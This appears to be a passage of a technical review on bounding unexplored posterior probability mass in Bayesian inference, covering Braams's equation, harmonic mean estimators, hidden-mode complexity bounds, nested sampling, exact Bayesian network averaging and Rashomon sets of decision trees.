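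If no hypothesis repeats, the equation has no finite solution. For any positive x, x/(1 − e<sup>−x</sup>) is greater than 1, so every term on the right-hand side is greater than Z/n. With no repeats there are n terms, so the right-hand side is greater than Z however large Z is. Good–Turing fails in the same way, since all the draws are singletons and the estimated missing mass is 100%. Knowing the weights does not solve this problem, because only repeats give evidence that the space of probable hypotheses is limited.

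When few draws are repeats, both methods give a high U. If n draws contain m distinct hypotheses, both estimates are at least 2m/n − 1. In George and McCulloch's noisy problem, 3,200 draws contained 2,932 distinct models, so both methods would have estimated U at 83.3% or more. The true value was 83.5%.

A less obvious failure occurs when all the found hypotheses are heavy. If 10,000 draws all land on A, Braams's equation puts U at about e<sup>−10,000</sup>, which is effectively zero. But 10,000 draws would miss a second hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.00001 nine times out of ten. The equation accounts for missed hypotheses only to the extent that their weights resemble those of the found ones, so it gives a best guess, not an upper limit. It also ignores the size of the hypothesis space. If A, B and C were the only hypotheses, it would still put U at 9.0%.

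### A probability distribution for the missing weight

In the second half of his paper, Braams develops a statistical model that gives a whole distribution for W. The analyst first assigns each hypothesis a base probability. The model then treats every weight as a random draw from a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, with an average proportional to the base probability. A parameter α controls how closely the weights follow the base probabilities, and the analyst chooses the α that best fits the found weights. U then has a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, whose average is

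αY / (α + n)

where Y is the total base probability of the hypotheses not found.

For the running example, we can use the prior probabilities as the base probabilities. The hypotheses not found then have Y = 0.7. The best-fitting α is about 1.55, which gives an average U of 9.4% and a 5% chance that U is above 26%. Unlike the equation for Z, this model gives a usable answer when no draw repeats, and it correctly gives U = 0 when the found set is the whole space.

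Its answer can also be badly wrong. Suppose A, B and C each had a likelihood of 30 instead of 60, 20 and 10. The found weights would then be exactly proportional to the priors. Braams notes that the distribution of W then shrinks to a single point, because every hypothesis not found must also have a likelihood of 30. This gives W = 0.7 × 30 = 21 and U = 70%, with no uncertainty. Yet ten draws from such a posterior would all land on A, B or C only about six times in a million. Exact proportionality will be rare, but the example shows how strongly the result can depend on the assumed link between found and unfound weights. Braams leaves open how much his results depend on the choice of model, and suggests trying the Pitman–Yor process as an alternative.

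### Why the harmonic mean estimator fails

An older way to estimate Z from posterior draws looks even simpler: average 1/likelihood over the draws and take the reciprocal, which gives the harmonic mean of the likelihoods. In theory this is correct. Hypothesis h is drawn with probability prior × likelihood / Z, so it contributes prior/Z to the average of 1/likelihood. The priors sum to 1, so the average is 1/Z.

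In the running example, the average is (6/60 + 3/20 + 1/10)/10 = 0.035, and the estimate of Z is 28.6. If the unfound weights add up to 1, Z is actually 10, so the estimate is almost three times the true value. The resulting estimate of U is 69%, while the true value is 10%.

The error arises because each hypothesis contributes to the average in proportion to its prior, while the sampler draws in proportion to the posterior. A, B and C hold only 0.3 of the prior, so 70% of the average has to come from hypotheses that the sampler seldom draws. Suppose the remaining 0.7 of the prior belongs to one hypothesis with a likelihood of one in a million. Z is then almost exactly 9. The sampler draws that hypothesis about once in 13 million draws, and until then the estimate of Z settles near 30 and looks stable. If the hypothesis turns up among the first 10,000 draws, the average jumps by 100 and the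 estimate of Z falls to about 0.01.

As likelihoods approach zero, the variance of the average grows without limit. Braams says that the method, used in isolation, "is understood to be a terrible tool", and that Rao–Blackwellisation does not improve it. The damaging hypotheses appear at most once, so there are no repeated counts to average over.

The same calculation works well with a better numerator than the prior. The analyst can use any function whose sum over the whole space is known, and average its ratio to the weight. George and McCulloch's estimator does this with a function that equals the weight for hypotheses in F and zero elsewhere. The ratio is then always 1 or 0, so no single draw can distort the average.

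Physicists also use the method to compare two similar distributions, and call it reciprocal importance sampling. One can raise the likelihood to a power that goes from 0 to 1 in small steps. At power 0 the weights are the priors, which sum to 1. Each step gives the ratio of two neighbouring sums, and multiplying the ratios leads to Z.

Braams also proposes estimating the sum at the other end of the sequence, where the distribution is sharply peaked. Draws repeat there, so his self-consistent equation can estimate the sum without relying on the known sum at power 0. He gives a formula that combines the two sources with an adjustable balance, but leaves the choice of balance to studies of particular applications.

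### Visit frequencies and renormalised weights

Many analysts don't estimate Z. They use visit frequencies or divide the weights by V. Dividing by V implicitly assumes that U is zero, as the opening section explained. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito measured the effect of this assumption in a regression for ozone levels with 35 candidate predictors and about 34 billion models. They computed every weight, which took 150 processors about 20 hours, and then compared three methods with the exact answer. A Gibbs sampler, a form of MCMC, supplied visit frequencies. Two search algorithms, Bayesian adaptive sampling and a stochastic search by Berger and Molina, supplied renormalised weights. They ran each method ten times, with 10,000 iterations per run.

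Each method estimated every predictor's inclusion probability, which is the total posterior probability of all the models that contain it. The table shows estimates for four of the 35 predictors from the first run of each method.

| Predictor | Exact | Visit frequency | Adaptive sampling | Berger and Molina's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity × inversion height | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.929 | 0.077 |
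| Temperature × inversion height | 0.349 | 0.346 | 0.091 | 0.975 |
| Temperature × visibility | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.965 | 0.879 |
| Wind speed | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

Some of the renormalised estimates were also misleadingly stable. For humidity × inversion height, the estimates from ten runs of adaptive sampling had a standard deviation of 0.034, less than a tenth of the error. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito noticed that the estimates were biased towards the best model found. Adaptive sampling overestimated the inclusion probabilities of six predictors, five of which were in that model, and underestimated the rest.

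Their figures also give a lower bound on the posterior mass the searches missed. In a typical run, the thousand best models found held about 4% of the posterior for adaptive sampling and about 3% for Berger and Molina's search. Every other model found weighed less than these, so if each iteration added at most one model, the found sets held at most about 39% and 28% of the posterior, and U was at least about 61% and 72%.

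The Gibbs sampler also missed most of the posterior. Its best thousand models held about 5%. Yet its inclusion probabilities were accurate, because they were estimated from frequencies among the draws, which doesn't require finding every model that matters. If 56% of the posterior belongs to models with a certain predictor, then about 56% of the draws will contain that predictor, even if no model ever occurs twice. With 10,000 independent draws, the typical error is at most 0.005, whatever U is. A large U therefore doesn't prevent the sampler from estimating the probability of a broad property that many hypotheses share.

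The comparison changes both how the methods search and how they turn the output into probabilities. García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito attribute part of the bias to searches that use estimated inclusion probabilities to decide where to look next. Renormalising the Gibbs sampler's output might have done better than either search.

The error can occur even when the search finds good models. On the larger ozone problem, with 65 candidate predictors, the thousand best models from each method had almost the same total weight. But the median model, which contains every predictor with an inclusion probability above one half, varied a great deal. Over ten runs, adaptive sampling gave eight different median models and Berger and Molina's search gave ten. Visit frequencies gave the same one nine times, and the remaining run differed because of a single predictor with an inclusion probability of 0.497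 and an estimated error of 0.002.

To estimate the probability of a single hypothesis, however, its weight is more useful than its visit count. The best model in the 35-predictor problem had a posterior probability of 0.0009, so 10,000 draws would visit it about nine times, and the estimate from that count would typically be off by a third. Dividing the model's weight by George and McCulloch's estimate of Z can be more accurate, provided F holds enough of the posterior. When U is 61% or more, as in adaptive sampling here, dividing by V instead gives an estimate over 2.5 times the true probability.

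Braams's method of dividing by the probability of being found also lets us use the weights for broad properties. In the running example, A and C count as 6.01 and 1.57 out of 9.89, so the probability that the truth is A, C or a missed hypothesis of a similar kind is 0.77. Plain renormalisation gives 7/9, or 0.78, for A and C alone. The difference is small because U is small, and it grows with the mass that the draws have missed.

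### Adding up the evidence mode by mode

All these estimators measure only the region where the draws fall. For the chain confined to the mode containing A, B and C, George and McCulloch's second run will land on A or B about eight times in nine, so the estimate of Z will be close to 9 even if the true Z is 100.

An analyst who knows that a chain is confined to one mode can estimate the evidence of each mode separately. Suppose a second chain, started elsewhere, finds a mode containing hypotheses D and E with weights 30 and 10. In a further run inside that mode, 80% of the draws land on D or E, so the mode's estimated evidence is 40/0.8 = 50. The first mode's is 9, so it holds an estimated 9/59, or about 15%, of their combined posterior mass, however many chains ended up in each. Pooling visit frequencies over ten chains, nine of which had started near A, would have given the first mode 90%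 of the mass.

If the hypotheses in a mode form a continuum, the analyst needs an integral instead of a sum. Braams mentions nested sampling and bridge sampling as methods designed for finding Z, and importance sampling as a basic tool within such methods. In importance sampling, the analyst draws from an auxiliary distribution whose total is known, such as a bell curve fitted to the mode, and averages the ratio of weight to auxiliary density. The result is reliable only if the auxiliary distribution covers the whole mode.

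The discovered modes add up to 9 + 50 = 59. No weight is negative, so undiscovered modes can only increase Z. This makes 59 a lower bound on Z, apart from sampling error and provided that the modes don't overlap. If Z is 100, undiscovered modes hold the other 41.

A lower bound on Z gives an upper bound on the probability of each found hypothesis. A's posterior probability is at most 6/59, or 0.10, whereas renormalising within the first mode gave 0.67. For the unexplored mass U, however, it gives only a lower bound. The found hypotheses have a total weight of 9 + 40 = 49, so U is at least 1 − 49/59, or 17%. The true figure here is 51%, but the two estimates are also consistent with 99%. An upper bound on U requires an upper bound on Z, which has to come from facts about the whole hypothesis space.

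## Why no method can bound the unexplored mass without assumptions

Evaluating individual hypotheses can't bound Z from above unless the analyst evaluates nearly all of them. The proof compares two posteriors, P and Q. Both give A, B and C their weights of 6, 2 and 1, and they agree on every other evaluated hypothesis. Under P, the unevaluated hypotheses together weigh almost nothing, so U is close to 0. Under Q, one unevaluated hypothesis, H, weighs 9, as much as the whole found set, so U is 1/2. The analyst's records are the same in both cases, so any formula applied to them returns the same bound, which must be at least 1/2 to be valid for Q. If H weighs 891, the bound must be at least 0.99. Only a cap on the prior or the likelihood limits how heavy H can be.

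In a large space, a search probably won't evaluate H. Suppose a search on P makes a billion evaluations in a space of 2<sup>40</sup> hypotheses. The average hypothesis has a 0.09% chance of being evaluated, so at least one has a chance no higher than that. Let H be that hypothesis, and let Q give it as much weight as all the others combined. When run on Q, the search behaves exactly as it would on P until it evaluates H, so it misses H at least 99.91% of the time.

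Suppose a method gives a correct bound with 95% confidence for every posterior. Under Q, it must report at least 1/2 in about 95% of runs, and nearly all of those runs never touch H. They look the same under P, so the method must also report at least 1/2 in about 95% of runs under P, even if the search has found nearly all the mass. This holds for any algorithm that gets information about the posterior only by evaluating hypotheses, no matter how it chooses them.

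The bounds for independent draws hold for every posterior, which is consistent with this because such draws carry information about hypotheses that nobody has evaluated. Half of all independent draws from Q would land on H, so the chance that ten draws all miss it is 1 in 1,024. Even independent draws can't guarantee relative accuracy when the missing mass is small. The proof also shows that no algorithm can produce independent draws for every posterior from a billion evaluations, since on Q it would output H about 0.09% of the time instead of half the time.

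### Hidden modes in smooth posteriors

H stands alone, whereas hypotheses made of continuous parameters have neighbours with similar weights. A heavy region must then have slopes around it, and a search might notice these. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, proved that in high dimensions this doesn't help enough. In their setting a hypothesis is a point with d coordinates, and each query gives the log density at one point, up to a constant, together with its gradient. They make two assumptions:

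- The gradient of the log density changes by at most L times the distance moved, so there are no sudden spikes.
- The average squared distance from the origin is at most M, so the mass isn't spread too far out.

For d of at least 5, LM of at least d, and ε below 1/32, any algorithm that guarantees draws within total variation distance ε of the target needs

(LM/(dε))<sup>Ω(d)</sup> queries

where Ω(d) means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to d.

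In their proof, He and Zhang hide a mode in one of many places. They start from a bell curve and add a faint plateau in a ring far from its centre. They pack the ring with balls that don't overlap, and create one alternative posterior for each ball by adding a mass of about 9ε inside it. Any two alternatives are more than 4ε apart in total variation distance. To tell them apart, an algorithm has to query inside the right ball, and the number of balls grows exponentially with d. The plateau lets more balls fit in the ring, because a bump that starts from higher ground needs less extra height and so can be narrower without being too steep.

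An exponential lower bound can be little obstacle in moderate dimensions if its base is close to 1. *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling* (Chak, 2024) gives explicit constants for d-dimensional posteriors close to a mixture of two bell curves, with at least a quarter of the mass in the narrower one. For any algorithm that makes fewer than roughly 1.082<sup>d</sup>/(5√(d + 2)) evaluations, there is such a posterior for which the algorithm's average estimate of the mass around the narrow mode is wrong by at least 1/8. This threshold is only about 53 evaluations at d = 100, but it is about 240 million at d = 300 and about 10<sup>32</sup> at d = 1,000.

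### Estimating Z is about as hard as sampling

Estimating Z doesn't avoid the difficulty of sampling. *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) showed that, for the large class of self-reducible problems, an efficient method for estimating Z gives an efficient method for sampling, and vice versa. A problem is self-reducible, roughly, if fixing one choice leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Variable selection has this structure because deciding whether to include one predictor leaves the same problem with one fewer predictor.

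To get Z from a sampler with 40 candidate predictors:

1. Draw from the posterior and check whether most of the models include the first predictor. Keep the more common case and record its share of the draws.
2. Sample again, only among models that agree with this choice, and do the same for the second predictor.
3. Continue until all 40 choices are fixed and one model remains.
4. Multiply the 40 shares to estimate that model's posterior probability, and divide its weight by the result. This gives Z.

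Each share is about one half or more, so it's easy to estimate. With 4,000 independent draws per round, the typical relative error in Z is at most about 10%. Unlike Good–Turing, Braams's equation or George and McCulloch's estimator, this method works even if no model is drawn twice, but it requires a working sampler for each of the 40 restricted problems.

The textbook chapter *Sampling and counting* proves a version of this for matchings, which are sets of edges in a network that share no endpoints. If the network has m edges, at most about 75m<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> draws are enough to estimate the number of matchings to within a relative error of about ε, with probability at least 3/4.

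Conversely, someone who can calculate the total weight of any restricted set of models can use those totals to sample. They compare the total weight of the models with the first predictor to the total without it, include the predictor with the corresponding probability, and repeat for each remaining predictor among models that match the choices already made.

The equivalence between sampling and estimating Z ignores polynomial factors in the running time, which can matter in practice. *The query complexity of sampling from strongly log-concave distributions in one dimension* (2021) points out that the two tasks differ in difficulty for one well-behaved class of distributions, and that a lower bound for estimating Z doesn't imply one for sampling.

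The equivalence means that an analyst whose sampler works on a particular posterior and on its restricted versions can also estimate Z, but it gives no way to tell whether the sampler works. If the chain is confined to one mode, the product of shares measures only that mode, as the earlier estimators do.

### What the hardness of counting implies

The hidden-hypothesis argument treats the posterior as a black box that returns one weight at a time. An analyst usually also has the formula for the weights, and can sometimes use it to calculate Z easily without visiting every hypothesis. For example, if the predictors in a regression are uncorrelated, the noise level is known and the prior treats each predictor separately, then every weight is a product with one factor per predictor. Z is then a product of 40 sums with two terms each, which accounts for every hypothesis.

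Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Valiant showed that computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is at least as hard as counting the accepting computations of any nondeterministic polynomial-time machine, and therefore NP-hard. The permanent can represent the number of ways to assign n jobs to n workers, one each, when each worker can do only some of the jobs. This number is the evidence Z for a posterior in which every valid assignment has weight 1.

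But this concerns the exact value, and a bound on U needs only an approximate Z. An efficient randomised algorithm can approximate the permanent to any chosen relative error. Even approximation is hard for some other problems, and Miklós gives the example of counting independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two connected. An efficient algorithm for approximating that count would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists believe.

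These results are about whole classes of problems. They imply that, under standard conjectures, no fast algorithm works for every network, but a particular network may be easy to solve. For example, a network with n points and no connections has exactly 2<sup>n</sup> independent sets. So a proof that Z is hard to approximate in general is not evidence that a particular posterior has hidden mass or that its Z is hard to find.

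### Which assumptions remove the obstacle

The objection that nobody designs real posteriors to defeat a sampler is, I think, valid but limited, because the hidden-hypothesis argument doesn't need an adversary. Chak accepts that an efficient algorithm may well exist for a particular posterior, and that the lower bound no longer applies if accurate information about the posterior went into the choice of algorithm or starting point.

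If H is at a random position, a billion evaluations miss it 99.91% of the time. An analyst who gave such an H a 1% chance of existing before the search should still give it a 0.9991% chance after the search finds nothing. Any estimate of U then depends on that 1%, which didn't come from the search.

A search does better than this when heavy hypotheses have heavy neighbours. Suppose that adding or removing one predictor never changes a model's weight by more than a factor of ten. About 10,700 models are within three such changes of H, and each weighs at least a thousandth as much as H. A billion models picked at random would include about ten of these, which the analyst could follow up. But this limit is an assumption about models that nobody has evaluated, and it often fails. With plenty of data, dropping one important predictor can reduce a model's weight by a factor of millions.

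**Smoothness and minimum width.** For continuous parameters, a limit on how steep the log density can be sets a minimum width for a mode of a given height. Suppose a region is divided into cubes small enough that the log density changes by at most 0.1 between a cube's centre and any other point in it. Evaluating the density at every centre then gives the region's total weight to within about 11%. He and Zhang use a grid of this kind in an algorithm whose number of evaluations matches the form of their lower bound. Such a grid removes the obstacle when there are few parameters, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten cubes along each axis, three parameters need 1,000 evaluations and twenty need 10<sup>20</sup>.

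Stronger smoothness helps further. Holzmüller and Bach (2023), in *Convergence Rates for Non-Log-Concave Sampling and Log-Partition Estimation*, studied log densities with more derivatives and found that the best possible rates for sampling and for estimating log Z are sometimes equal to those for finding the highest point of the density, and sometimes faster. These optimisation rates improve with each additional derivative, though in the worst case they are still slow in high dimensions.

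An analyst can sometimes derive a limit on steepness from the formula for the likelihood. Evaluations alone can't confirm the limit, because a steep bump could lie between the points evaluated. The grid also needs a limit on the mass outside the region it covers.

Knowing the number of modes doesn't make them easy to find. In Chak's two-mode example, even if the analyst knows there are two modes and has found one, the other could still lie in any of exponentially many directions. Knowing that there is only one mode doesn't guarantee that the sampler has found most of the mass either. Chak constructs posteriors whose density falls along every straight line out from a single peak, but more slowly inside a narrow cone. The cone holds at least half of the mass, and finding it also takes exponentially many evaluations in general. In practice, the number of modes is rarely known. Chak notes that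 using a method that first searches for modes and then jumps between them means implicitly assuming that the search found them all.

**Modes of the same shape.** *Beyond Log-concavity* (2017) gives a guarantee for mixtures of bell curves with unknown centres, provided they all have the same covariance, meaning the same widths and orientation. The method, simulated tempering, also samples flattened versions of the posterior, in which the valleys are shallow enough to cross. If the covariances of two bell curves differ by even a constant factor, tempering can take exponential time.

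If two Gaussian modes in 40 dimensions have equal mass but one is half as wide as the other, flattening the density by taking its square root leaves the narrow mode with about a millionth of the mass. A chain sampling the flattened density therefore almost never finds it. An analyst can't check that all the modes have the same shape without having already found them.

**Log-concavity.** A density is log-concave if its logarithm curves downwards or is straight along every line. This rules out separate modes and Chak's narrow cone. *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2026) reports that when the downward curvature varies by at most a factor of two, the number of queries needed for a fixed accuracy grows more slowly than any power of d. Log-concavity is also the easiest assumption to check, since it can follow from the density's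 formula, as it does for the posterior of a logistic regression with a Gaussian prior. But it excludes posteriors with many modes, where people worry most about unexplored mass.

Chak relaxes the condition by allowing extra modes inside a ball around the origin. If the ball's radius is below a certain multiple of √d, the computation required is polynomial, because the ball has so little volume that the algorithm can flatten the density inside it and correct for this afterwards. Above a larger multiple of √d, the computation required is exponential in general. For some Bayesian neural networks, Chak derives from the architecture and the prior that the correction would work, but it is uncertain whether anyone can sample the flattened distribution in polynomial time.

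**Smoothed gradients.** Diffusion samplers blur the density with noise and use the gradient of its log. He and Zhang note that polynomially many queries are enough with accurate estimates of these gradients, and *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) explains that the usual hidden-mode construction no longer works. A blurred gradient depends on the density over a wide area, so it can reveal a mode that no ordinary query has touched. But if a posterior is known only through its weights, the analyst has to estimate the blurred gradient by averaging over that area, and the estimate will be wrong if it misses the mode.

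An analyst could try to test directly whether a chain has reached its target distribution instead of justifying any of these assumptions. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that this is also hard in general. Their test receives the rule for the chain's moves, its starting point and a correct upper limit on how long it takes to converge. It only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its target by time t from one that is still far away at a constant multiple of t. If such a test always ran in polynomial time, every problem in the complexity class SZK could be solved in polynomial time, which computer scientists believe is impossible. If the test has to cover every starting point, the problem is coNP-hard. Both results apply to all possible convergence tests, although a test may still work well for a particular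 chain.

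## Guaranteed bounds from what is known about the whole hypothesis space

A guaranteed upper limit on U requires facts that hold for unevaluated hypotheses, because evaluating other hypotheses does not limit how much posterior probability these could have. Two such facts are often available. The priors sum to 1, so the analyst knows how much prior probability lies outside the found set. The formula for the likelihood may also show that no hypothesis can have a likelihood above some value L.

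Replacing the likelihood of every unfound hypothesis by L can only increase their total weight, so

W ≤ (prior probability not yet covered) × L

U = W/(V + W) rises with W, so this limit on W also limits U. In the running example, A, B and C each have a prior of 0.1, which leaves 0.7 for the unfound hypotheses. Suppose the analyst can prove that nothing fits the data better than A, whose likelihood is 60. Then W is at most 0.7 × 60 = 42, and U is at most 42/51, or 82%. This excludes the earlier case where W was 91, since at least one unfound hypothesis would need a likelihood of 130 or more. If the analyst can prove that no unfound hypothesis has a likelihood above 1, then W is at most 0.7 and U is at most 7.2%.

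The bound holds however the analyst obtained the found set, even if the chain was stuck in one mode or somebody guessed the set. But in a large space, the search barely reduces the uncovered prior mass. If all 2<sup>40</sup> models in variable selection have the same prior, a billion evaluations cover 0.09% of it, so the tightness of the bound depends almost entirely on the cap L.

### Why large data sets make a loose cap useless

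When the data are discrete, the likelihood is a probability, so 1 is always a valid cap. Suppose the best hypothesis found gave each of 1,000 yes/no observations a probability of 0.9. Its likelihood is 0.9<sup>1000</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>-46</sup>. A cap of 1 is more than 10<sup>45</sup> times higher, so the resulting limit on U is indistinguishable from 100%.

A much tighter cap also fails, because the likelihood of independent observations is a product with one factor per observation. A cap that exceeds A's likelihood by only 1% per observation exceeds it by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 observations and 10<sup>43</sup> after 10,000. With 1,000 observations and a prior of 0.1 for A, the analyst would have to reduce the uncovered prior to about 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to guarantee that U is below 10%.

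More data help if the cap lies below the best likelihood found. Suppose the analyst could prove that every unfound hypothesis has a likelihood at least 1% lower than A's per observation. After 1,000 observations the cap would be about 0.00004 of A's likelihood, and even with 0.7 of the prior uncovered, U would be at most 0.03%. But the analyst can prove this only after finding every hypothesis that fits nearly as well as A.

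### Nested sampling

Nested sampling, a standard method for estimating Z, reduces the uncovered prior without evaluating every hypothesis in it. The algorithm starts with n live points, which are hypotheses drawn at random from the prior, and repeats two steps:

1. Remove the live point with the lowest likelihood and make that likelihood the new threshold.
2. Draw a replacement from the part of the prior where the likelihood is above the threshold.

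Each removal cuts off about 1/(n + 1) of the remaining prior probability, called the prior volume. After k removals, about e<sup>−k/n</sup> of it is left. With 500 live points, reaching 0.001 takes about 3,450 removals, and the volume estimate is then typically off by about 12%. The algorithm multiplies the likelihood of each removed point by the volume cut off with it and adds the products to a running total for Z. This total includes hypotheses that nobody evaluated, since each removed point represents a whole layer of the prior. The analyst then calculates U as 1 − V/Z.

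The usual stopping rule multiplies the remaining volume by the highest likelihood among the live points, and stops the run when the product is a small share of the running total. This repeats the prior-times-likelihood calculation, but uses an estimated volume instead of the uncovered prior and the highest likelihood so far instead of a proven cap. Suppose the running total is 50, the remaining volume is 0.001 and the best live point has a likelihood of 400. The remaining evidence appears to be at most 0.4, less than 1% of the total, so the run stops.

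Now suppose that a narrow mode with a likelihood of 10<sup>8</sup> occupies a thousandth of the remaining volume. It holds 10<sup>-6</sup> of the prior and weighs 100, twice the running total. If a mode holds a fraction f of the current volume, the probability that none of n independent live points lies in it is

(1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

With f = 0.001 and n = 500, this is 61%. In that case the run's estimate of Z is usually about 50, although the true value is about 150.

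A mode can also lose all its live points. Programs often find replacement points by a short random walk from an existing live point, or by drawing from a region fitted around the live points, and these methods seldom reach a mode again once its last point is gone. The number of points in a mode drifts up and down, so the chance of losing the mode at some stage of the run is higher than the chance the formula gives for any one moment. Tall, narrow modes are most at risk because broad modes fill nearly all of the volume while the threshold is low. A narrow mode's share grows only when the threshold has risen past the tops of the broad ones.

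The sampler needs about 3/f live points to keep the chance of a miss at any one moment below 5%. That is 3,000 in this example and 3 million for f = 10<sup>-6</sup>. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of live points.

If every replacement were an exact draw from the restricted prior, the volume estimate would be valid even if a mode had no live points in it. Combined with a proved cap on the likelihood, the estimate would give an upper limit on the remaining evidence that holds with high probability for any posterior. With a cap of 10<sup>8</sup>, the volume would have to shrink to 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> before the remaining evidence fell below 1% of the running total. This takes only about 9,600 steps with 500 live points. But at that stage, drawing from the prior until a draw exceeds the threshold takes about 200 million attempts for one exact replacement, so finding replacements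 still requires the work of searching for hidden hypotheses.

### Exact totals for Bayesian networks

Some hypothesis spaces have enough structure for a computer to calculate Z exactly. A Bayesian network is a loop-free diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Each possible diagram is a hypothesis, and ten variables allow about 10<sup>18</sup> of them. *Bayesian Model Averaging Using the k-best Bayesian Network Structures* (Tian, He and Ram, 2012) searches for the k networks with the highest weights and divides their total weight by the exact Z.

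The exact calculation uses dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems once and reuses the results. A network's log weight is the sum of one score per variable, and each score depends only on that variable and its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The program can therefore work through sets of variables instead of networks. With 17 variables, there are 131,072 sets. Time and memory still grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the practical limit is about 20 variables.

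| Data set | Variables | Rows of data | Networks kept | Their share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 150 | 900 | 1.000 |
| Nursery | 9 | 12,960 | 100 | 1.000 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 10 | 958 | 1,000 | 0.759 |
| Letter | 17 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.156 |
| Synthetic | 15 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.000003 |
| Zoo | 17 | 101 | 100 | 0.00000001 |

The last column is 1 − U. Tian and colleagues prove that if a claim's renormalised probability is p, its true probability lies between (1 − U)p and (1 − U)p + U. For tic-tac-toe, a renormalised probability of 0.9 means a true probability between 0.68 and 0.92. For Zoo, the interval runs from almost 0 to almost 1.

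In the synthetic data, the networks ranked below the hundredth hold nearly the whole posterior, even though the hundredth is 2,406 times less probable than the best. The best network has a posterior probability of only 2.6 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, so each network below the hundredth has a probability of at most about 10<sup>-10</sup>, and there must be at least nine billion of them. A steep drop in probability down a ranked list can therefore mislead readers about how much of the posterior remains.

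On the same data, the 100 best networks nevertheless identified the true network's connections almost as well as exact averaging over all networks did. The interval for the true probability allows for the worst case, in which all the missing networks agree with each other and disagree with the found ones. Here, many of the missing networks presumably had the same important connections as the found ones.

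### Complete lists of near-best hypotheses

Beyond about 20 variables, a program can sometimes still list every network whose weight is within a chosen factor of the best one's. In *Finding All Bayesian Network Structures within a Factor of Optimal*, Liao, Sharma and colleagues (2018) did this with factors of 3, 20 and 150 on data sets with up to 57 variables. They adapted rules from programs that search for the single best network. For example, suppose replacing a variable's parents with a smaller subset of them raises the weight by more than the chosen factor. The replacement is always allowed, because removing arrows can't create a loop. The program can therefore discard every network with the larger set of parents without examining each one.

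How well this works depends on the data as much as on the number of variables. For a data set with 48 variables, the search for the 1,274 networks within a factor of 150 took 1.3 seconds. For two others, with 17 and 25 variables but thousands of rows, the search reached the 24-hour time limit before finishing. Liao and colleagues also limited the search to 150,000 networks. On lung cancer data with 57 variables and 32 rows, it reached that limit even at a factor of 3, so that list may be incomplete.

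If a list contains every network within a factor of 150 of the best, each network outside it has less than 1/150 of the best network's posterior probability. But with 10<sup>18</sup> possible networks, the missing ones could together have almost 10<sup>16</sup> times the probability of the best. In the tic-tac-toe example, the networks ranked below the thousandth are each at least 21,700 times less probable than the best, yet together they hold 24% of the posterior. Liao and colleagues don't try to bound the missing share. They regard the networks outside the list as not credible and leave them out of the average.

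In *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs*, Fan, Pan and McCormick (2026) measured the effect of leaving hypotheses out. They studied telomere length, a marker of cellular ageing, in groups of people defined by race, age, gender, education and work stress. Each hypothesis merged some of these groups and gave the merged groups the same average. An algorithm listed all 2,435 hypotheses within a chosen tolerance of the best one. Group averages based on this list differed from those of a reference MCMC run by 0.734 on average. They then made 300 weighted random runs that tended to start near the list but could reach every hypothesis, and the difference fell to 0.000. The list had also given the surprising result that telomeres lengthen with age among White people, which appeared to be an artefact of using only the listed hypotheses.

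On data about charitable donations, a list of 123 hypotheses gave a difference of only 0.050 from the reference, so restricting the hypotheses doesn't always do much harm. The reference was a chain that recorded 3,000 states, so close agreement with it doesn't prove that either method covered the whole posterior.

The most complete lists so far are for decision trees, which classify cases by a sequence of yes/no questions. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf, or end point, and lists all trees within a given percentage of the best score. These trees form a Rashomon set, meaning a set of nearly equally good models. The program builds trees step by step and calculates the score each unfinished tree would have if every unfinished part classified its cases as well as possible.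 If that score is still outside the limit, the program discards every completion of the tree at once.

On a small benchmark called Monk2, a method that lists trees meeting a quality threshold found about 10<sup>8</sup> of them in 46 seconds. In the same time, a program that samples trees from a Bayesian posterior found 488 distinct ones. Most of the trees from this sampler and the other comparison methods did not meet the threshold. The sampler targeted a posterior with its own prior, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much posterior mass it missed.

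The list can give a guaranteed bound on U if the score determines the posterior. Suppose that each extra misclassified case divides a tree's weight by e, that the leaf penalty acts as the prior on the same scale, and that the best tree has a score of 0.2. Any tree missing from the list scores more than 10% worse than the best, so its weight is below e<sup>−0.02n</sup> times the best tree's, where n is the number of cases. There are about 8.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> trees with up to four levels of questions about 20 yes/no features. With 1,000 cases, the missing trees could together weigh 17 billion times as much as the best tree, so the bound is useless. With 10,000 cases, their total weight is below 10<sup>−60</sup> of the best tree's, and U is practically zero. More data tighten the bound because each additional case lowers the cap on a missing tree's weight, relative to the best tree's, by the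 same factor.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a later program that generates the trees in order of score, up to a hundred times faster than Xin and colleagues' program. Whenever the analyst stops, the last tree listed sets a proved cap on how good any unlisted tree can be. Arslan and colleagues tested trees with three to five levels and lists of up to a million trees.

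*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous measurements such as age, where a question can use any threshold between two observed values. Moving a threshold past m cases changes the classification route of only those m, so it can improve the best achievable result by at most m errors. If a threshold misses the limit by ten errors, the program can therefore skip all thresholds fewer than ten cases away. Smoothness assumptions for continuous parameters similarly limit how fast quality can change between neighbouring hypotheses, but here the limit follows from the definition of the score.

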